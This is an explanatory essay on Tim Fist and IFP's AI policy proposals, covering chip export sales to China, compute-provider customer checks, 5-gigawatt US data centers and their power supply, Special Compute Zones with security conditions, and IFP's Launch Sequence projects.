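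It starts with memory. An H200 uses six stacks of a type of fast memory called HBM3e, and the newer B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Making 100,000 H200s takes 600,000 stacks.
2. The same stacks would be enough for 600,000 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s, so each H200 displaces 0.75 of a B200.
3. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375.
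4. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion, and 3,375 ÷ 1,979 = 1.7.

Each H200 made for China would therefore cost US customers 1.7 times the processing performance that China gains.

This is the maximum loss, because the calculation assumes that memory makers can't increase their output. That is close to true for 2026. The three big makers had sold out, and when Nvidia paused H200 production in March, it reportedly moved the capacity to its next generation of chips for US customers. The ratio also depends on which input is scarcest. An H200 has one processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and a B200 has two. If dies ran short before memory did, each H200 would displace only about half a B200, and the loss would be about 1.1 times.

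IFP found only weak evidence that selling China the H200s Nvidia had already made diverts chips from US customers. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025, and its quarterly sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025. Selling China a chip that no US customer wants diverts nothing. But the hourly price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025. Chinese buyers were also reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that sellers asked online in the United States, though some large US customers paid under $20,000. IFP would count a sale as diversion if even one US customer wanted the chip at the Chinese price, a test so strict that few discounted sales could pass it.

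Licensed sales to China have probably displaced few Blackwell chips so far. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of these sales in its third quarter would be about 90,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Even if Nvidia had made all of them new, they would have displaced at most 67,000 B200s, compared with a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025.

### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, because Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and Huawei loses the customers and revenue it needs to catch up. Fist made a similar point when he told Congress that DeepSeek's reliance on American chips gives Washington leverage. Washington will lose that leverage if withholding the chips pushes China to replace them.

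IFP replies that Huawei already sells everything it can make, so an American chip would add to China's total without taking a sale from Huawei. IFP expected Huawei's output to be only 1 to 2 percent of US production in 2026. It also argues that Beijing will make sure Huawei has customers whatever Washington does. In 2025, for example, Chinese regulators barred purchases of the H20. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) supports this second point, noting that China's drive for domestic chips long predates the US restrictions and that Beijing wants foreign chips only to fill the gaps.

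The first reply matters more, but it holds only while Huawei can't expand, so the IFP reports also call for tighter controls on the equipment China needs to make chips. Khan and colleagues cite a forecast that Huawei's main manufacturer would raise production 2.75 times during 2026. If growth like that continued, American sales would start to replace Huawei's, and the case for selling would improve. Khan and colleagues also concede that a complete ban could push DeepSeek's engineers into improving Huawei's software, though they say Beijing is already making the engineers do this.

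Fist and his colleagues have mostly asked for conditions on chip sales to countries other than China. *The H20 Problem* praised one part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which let some foreign data center companies import more chips if they accepted location verification. IFP wanted to extend the idea by putting lighter controls on chips with location verification than on chips without it. Fist objected to the 2025 chip deal with the United Arab Emirates because of its weak safeguards, according to TBPN Digest's summary of his interview. The Trump administration also struck a deal with Saudi Arabia on the trip that produced the UAE deal. It has since created the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of American chips, models and services abroad, and IFP's page on Fist lists a March 2026 report on how to run the program. Khan and colleagues had warned that Chinese cloud companies with enough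 H200s could compete with those exports.

### What cloud companies could check

A company that rents out chips can cut a customer off, whereas a buyer keeps the chip for good. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues wanted governments to make use of this power. They compared compute providers with airlines, which have to keep planes secure, record who flies, check identities and refuse boarding to some passengers. A provider would similarly protect its customers' models from theft and record how much compute each customer used. It would also verify customers' identities, check that their work matched what they had reported, and cut off those that broke the rules.

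Providers already have much of the information needed to identify large training runs because they use it for billing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent utilization, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for that long. The provider would bill the customer for about 70 million chip-hours. A customer billed for one million chip-hours could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the provider could rule out a reportable run without seeing any code or data.

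A cloud provider can't tell from a large customer's bill whether the customer is training a model or running one. Heim and colleagues think the provider could probably tell from basic technical data on how the chips are working. It would need access to the customer's code and data to check which data went into a model, or whether the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities. A customer might also disguise its work or divide it among several providers, although training a large model worked best with all the chips in one place.

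The same executive order told the Commerce Department to impose know-your-customer rules, like those for banks, on US providers with foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to report American customers that used compute on the same scale, too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

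Meanwhile, Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. Heim and Egan, another author of the 2024 paper, later argued in a CNAS article that America should rent chips to China rather than sell them. Many in Congress want to restrict both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described mixed signals in January, when the government reopened H200 sales to China just as Congress was growing more interested in limiting remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would put such limits into law, and in 2026 its supporters were still urging Congress to pass it.

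The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers closed part of the gap by requiring the identity check from the 2024 paper, but it doesn't require the records of compute. Those records would be useful because a shell company that can fool a chip distributor can probably fool a data center too, whereas an unknown firm with a bill for tens of millions of chip-hours is much harder to overlook.

One objection is privacy, since a government could misuse records of what companies compute. Heim and colleagues answer that the rules would cover only a few large corporate customers, and that providers would usually keep the records themselves until a law or warrant required disclosure. That is reasonable as long as the compute threshold stays high. But if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute, regulators will want to lower the threshold, and the rules will reach many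 more customers.

Foreign providers are harder to regulate. If only American companies check their customers, those who most want to avoid scrutiny can rent elsewhere, and foreign governments may not trust American providers with their own work. Heim and colleagues say the scheme needs international adoption, but they leave the legal details to others. US export controls give Washington some influence, but only over foreign data centers that want American chips.

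Some of the largest providers also have a stake in the companies they would be checking. Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, Amazon and Google are partners of Anthropic, and Google trains its own models in its own data centers. The rules proposed in the 2024 paper would also cover compute that a company uses internally, so Google would be verifying and reporting on itself. Regulators would need their own way to check its records.

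## What AI infrastructure and research does Fist want the United States to build?

Fist wants the United States to build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, each using as much power as several large nuclear plants, and to secure them against hackers working for foreign governments. He made the case in IFP's three-part series *Compute in America* (2024). Brian Potter wrote the first part, on the engineering of data centers, and Fist wrote the other two with Arnab Datta.

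### Why 5 gigawatts?

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year for 15 years, according to the second part, Fist and Datta's *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (2024). Developers can achieve some of that growth without a bigger cluster by training for longer or using more of each chip's capacity. OpenAI did both with GPT-4, which took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 on a cluster only about six times as fast. Training lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the chips ran at 33 percent of their peak speed instead of 20 percent.

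Neither method can go much further:

1. Once a training run would last more than about 14 months, the developer does better to wait and start later with better chips and methods. That is 4.4 times as long as GPT-4's run.
2. Chips can't run at more than 100 percent of their peak speed. Reaching it, which is close to impossible, would gain a factor of 2.5 over the best clusters of 2024.
3. Together these save a factor of 4.4 × 2.5 = 11. At fivefold growth a year, demand rises that much in 18 months.

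After that, developers need faster clusters, which means more chips as well as better ones. Fist and Datta took the 5 GW figure from industry plans, mainly a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wanted as soon as 2028, and found that it fitted the trend. They expected such a cluster to have around a million chips, which matches 5 GW only loosely. Nvidia's B200 draws 1 kilowatt at its peak, so a million of them would need about 1 GW, or perhaps 2 GW with the rest of the servers and the cooling. Using 5 GW would take several million B200s or chips that draw much more power.

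The forecast has held up well so far. In early 2025 Fist and Datta wrote that a 5 GW cluster would be around 50 times larger than the biggest at the time, which implies that the biggest was about 100 megawatts (MW). In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating data center, xAI's Colossus 2, had 946 MW. To reach 5 GW, the largest site has to grow about fivefold in the four years to 2030, after growing roughly ninefold in less than two. The remaining gap may be smaller, because Epoch AI counts only the power for computing equipment and a cluster can span several sites.

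Companies also need data centers to run their models for customers. Fist and Datta compared five estimates of how much AI's worldwide power needs would grow from about 10 GW in 2024.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth in demand | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 130 GW | 2024–2030 |
| Chip production, with less power lost to cooling and other overheads | 105 GW | 2024–2030 |
| SemiAnalysis's data center forecasts | 90 GW | 2024–2028 |
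| SemiAnalysis's forecasts, with less power lost to overheads | 78 GW | 2024–2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | 20 GW | 2024–2030 |

Over the same six years, US government forecasters expected American power generation to grow by only 30 GW. Fist and Datta concluded that most new AI data centers would have to go abroad unless the United States built power plants faster.

They rely most on the 130 GW estimate, which is the highest and contains an arithmetic error. It assumes that chip shipments grow 50 percent a year from 4.8 million in 2023, which they say gives around 40 million a year by 2030, but the correct figure is about 82 million. Comparing world demand with American supply overstates the shortage, since nobody expected every data center to be in the United States. But the shortage doesn't depend on the highest estimate. If three-quarters of the new capacity were in the United States, about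 the share of US companies' chips that IFP later assumed would stay in the country, data centers would use half of the expected new generation even under the Goldman Sachs forecast, and factories, homes and electric cars need some of it too.

Fist and Datta give three reasons for building in the United States. The companies with the biggest clusters will capture much of the economic value of AI. The US government can more easily oversee how developers train and release powerful models if they do it in the country. And American intelligence agencies are better placed to stop spies from stealing models that are kept there.

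### Why power is the bottleneck

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. In 2024, building one around H100s cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Fist and Datta calculated the electricity for one chip from its 700-watt peak draw, running at 80 percent of that, with a quarter more for cooling and other overheads, at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 = $552 a year

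Electricity for AI chips costs about 5 percent as much per year as the hardware, so doubling its price would add only about 5 percent to the bill. Power is the bottleneck because companies can't get it quickly. Waiting is expensive because the chips cost so much, and a chip that sits without power for a year loses a quarter of its useful life. Because idle chips are so expensive, they have to run day and night, so solar and wind power won't work without a lot of batteries.

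The grid is slow to add lines and connect new projects. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and by 2023 American companies were building only about 500 miles of line a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. Almost 12,000 energy projects were waiting for a connection in 2024, and developers typically withdraw more than 70 percent of such projects. Fist and Datta therefore favor generating power on site, known as "behind the meter" because the power doesn't pass through the public grid. xAI had already done this in Tennessee with around 14 mobile gas turbines.

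Gas is the fastest choice for a large new plant, which can take as little as three years. But by early 2025 the largest turbine maker, GE Vernova, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Large nuclear plants take too long, and only Russia and China had managed to start up small modular reactors, after 9 to 11 years of work on each. Fist and Datta are most hopeful about enhanced geothermal power, in which a company drills into hot rock, fractures it and pumps water through the cracks. In the third part of the series, *A Policy Playbook* (2025), they worked out what 5 GW would take:

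1. One unit has three wells. One sends cold water down and two bring hot water up.
2. Each unit generates 10 MW, so 5,000 MW takes 500 units.
3. 500 units need 1,500 wells, or 300 a year for five years.

Drilling that many wells is clearly possible. Oil and gas companies had drilled about 39,000 wells in five American regions over the previous five years, enough to support more than 130 GW on the same assumptions. The 10 MW assumption is more doubtful. A pilot project by the geothermal company Fervo produced 3.5 MW, and at that output 5 GW would take about 4,300 wells. The industry could probably drill those too, but each would earn much less, and investors already hesitate to fund plants that nobody has built at full size.

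Fist and Datta call this problem the "cost of uncertainty". NuScale was the first company to get a small reactor design approved in the United States. It lost its first customers, a group of Utah utilities, after rising costs led it to ask for a 50 percent higher price. Technology companies could easily absorb such an increase because power is such a small part of their costs. But they have mostly promised to buy electricity once a plant is running, so someone else has to pay to build it.

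### Special Compute Zones

Fist and his co-authors propose Special Compute Zones, regions where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for computing clusters of at least 5 GW. Zones could go on federal land, beside nuclear plants, on the sites of closing coal plants or above rock suited to geothermal power. In return, AI developers and data center companies would have to protect their models against the best government hackers.

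The bargain is meant to fix a market failure. If someone steals a model, the whole country bears the risk, but the developer alone pays to prevent the theft and may fall behind rivals who spend less. Getting power sooner could offset that disadvantage. Fist had taken the same approach to secure chips, with the government offering access to export markets in return.

RAND, a research organization, ranks AI security in five levels. Level 1 stops amateurs with $1,000 to spend, and Level 5 might stop a state operation with a budget of $1 billion. Fist and Datta aimed for Level 4, which stops the routine operations of the most capable states. They would start with existing federal standards for defense contractors and cloud companies. Because those standards weren't written for huge AI clusters, agencies such as the NSA would also help design the data centers, attack them to find weaknesses, screen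 the staff and guard hardware shipments. A hacker had already taken details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages in 2023, and prosecutors had charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for two Chinese companies.

Companies can decline this bargain, which weakens it. Federal environmental review applies mainly to projects that use federal land or money, so a company with private land, its own gas turbines and a willing state government gains less from a zone. Colossus 2 came close to 1 GW without a zone. The government would also lose its leverage if it gave everyone the same help.

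### Emergency powers and environmental review

Much of the plan relies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Title I would let the government move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues. Title III allows loans and purchase commitments, and the government could attach security conditions to them.

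Title III also lets the government act "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta think this might allow it to shorten or waive reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and even to override state environmental rules and local zoning. They concede that this would be "a break from current practice", because projects under the Defense Production Act have so far gone through NEPA review and federal regulations require it. A company would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on this reading to begin a multibillion-dollar project before a court had accepted it.

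They list several other ways to avoid delay:

- Agencies can use emergency procedures in place of the normal NEPA review, as the Defense Department did during the Gulf War.
- They can classify parts of a review, which makes it harder for opponents to sue.
- The defense secretary can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act on national security grounds.
- Agencies can create categorical exclusions, which are lists of activities that normally do little harm and don't need a full review.

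The last of these, categorical exclusions, is the most modest and has the best precedent. More than 99.5 percent of federal highway projects used them in fiscal year 2022, and those projects must still comply with laws such as the Clean Water Act. Fist and Datta wanted exclusions for early work such as design and test drilling, so that developers could draw on federal loans before the full review ended.

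### What the government did

President Biden issued an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, just before the *Playbook* came out. In March, IFP (2025) sent the Trump administration recommendations that Fist co-wrote for a national AI plan. IFP repeated the proposal for zones and asked the Defense Department to build a pilot cluster at Level 4, which no AI training data center had yet reached. The administration published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in July, along with an order on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

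| | Biden order, January 2025 | IFP proposals, February–March 2025 | Trump order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Federal sites | Federal and private sites | Federal sites, including military bases |
| Energy | New clean power only | All sources, with gas important at first | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal all qualify |
| Review | No full plan for faster permits, according to Fist and Datta | Emergency powers, exemptions and exclusions | New exclusions; federal aid below half of a project's cost presumed not to trigger NEPA |
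| Security | Some initial requirements | Defense against state hackers as a condition of help | No AI security requirement for developers |

The July order offers most of the help that Fist and Datta wanted but does not require the security they wanted in return. Data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand can qualify for loans, grants and faster permits. The order also revoked Biden's order, including its initial security requirements. It does not use the Defense Production Act. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects many of the order's provisions to need new regulations, which take a long time and are likely to be challenged in court.

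The Action Plan does more for security. According to TechTarget, it calls for secure data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, which is close to IFP's idea of a pilot cluster. On permits, it recommends new categorical exclusions and wider use of a federal program for tracking and speeding up approvals, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. None of this shows that IFP influenced the plan or the order, since categorical exclusions were already a common tool and Biden had already offered federal land.

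Fist was still asking for security measures in August 2026. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an IFP report, recommended that defense and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test the guidelines in a government facility. The report also asked Congress to ensure that the country has enough electricity and that companies can build data centers there.

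### Emissions, bills and public review

Fist and Datta acknowledge the emissions problem, but their proposal for limiting emissions became weaker between the two papers. In 2024 they proposed gas plants with carbon capture, which could cut emissions by around 90 percent. By 2025 they said that carbon capture faced the same scaling problems as nuclear power, and that gas would be the main power source in the near term anyway. Google's emissions had already risen 48 percent since 2019, largely because of data centers. A gas plant can take close to 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips last about four, so the plant's owners will want to keep burning gas long after the first chips are obsolete.

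Data centers could also raise household bills. When one buys power directly from an existing plant, as Amazon did with a nuclear plant, other customers may have to pay more to replace that power. New on-site plants avoid this because they add power. But if the government moves AI companies' turbine and transformer orders to the front, the utilities that serve households will wait longer for theirs. Fist and Datta treat priority orders as a way to solve the shortage, but in the short run such orders mostly shift it to other buyers.

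The loss of environmental review is the most serious objection. The *Playbook* says its legal tools can speed up projects "while maintaining appropriate environmental oversight". That is a fair description of categorical exclusions for design work, but it is hard to accept for secret reviews or for an exemption that applies regardless of the effect on an endangered species. These tools would also give little say to people who live near a 5 GW site, who would have the most reason to want it.

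The Carnegie Endowment argues for building AI infrastructure with allies, which would relieve the power shortage without waiting for American permits. US companies could still earn much of the profit, so the economic case for building at home would be somewhat weaker. The oversight and security case would weaken less, because Washington would have to rely on another government's laws and counterintelligence. That seems acceptable for running models in a close ally's country, but harder to accept for training the most powerful ones. The Gulf deals raise the same problem with less trusted partners.

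### The Launch Sequence

In August 2025, Fist and two colleagues wrote *Preparing for Launch*, the introduction to IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection about what the country should do with its AI. The collection began with 16 proposals for projects that companies won't build, or won't build soon enough, on their own.

Fist starts from differential technological development and argues that the order of inventions matters especially in AI. The same AI skills can help an attacker find a software flaw or help an engineer find and fix it, so it matters a great deal who finds it first. Markets won't reliably produce the better order, because nobody earns much from protecting the public or from research that everyone can use. A government or a philanthropist can change the order by paying for data, tools or research early.

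The right method depends on the field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use new AI tools as quickly as attackers, so speeding up defense may be enough. In biology, a virus could spread faster than anyone could deploy new vaccines or air-cleaning equipment, so the authors would also restrict some capabilities, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders and customers. They criticize AI safety researchers for relying too much on restricting access to dangerous capabilities. They also say the original version of differential development undervalues the benefits of faster progress, such as vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis.

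One defensive project, the Great Refactor, would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source libraries in Rust, a language that prevents most memory-handling errors. According to IFP, these errors cause around 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in software written in the older languages C and C++. The new code protects people only once they install it, and *Preparing for Launch* warns that slow government purchasing will delay installation in critical infrastructure.

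Biotech's Lost Archive is meant to speed up medicine. Companies send regulators long technical files on their drugs, including drugs that fail, but other researchers rarely see these files. The project would make them available for training AI.

IFP reopened the collection to new proposals in January 2026, offering authors $10,000 and help in finding funders. In the call for proposals, Fist and his colleagues reported that both projects had already attracted money. A philanthropic fund had formed to buy drug files from companies. Herbie Bradley, who wrote The Great Refactor, had won grants to explore setting up a nonprofit, though some of the money came from IFP. Fist and his colleagues also credited a proposal for new research institutions, called X-Labs, with inspiring a billion-dollar National Science Foundation program. *IFP Update* (2026) announced that a new research organization, Deliverome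 Bio, had launched through the collection in May 2026 to work on delivering precision medicines to the right cells.
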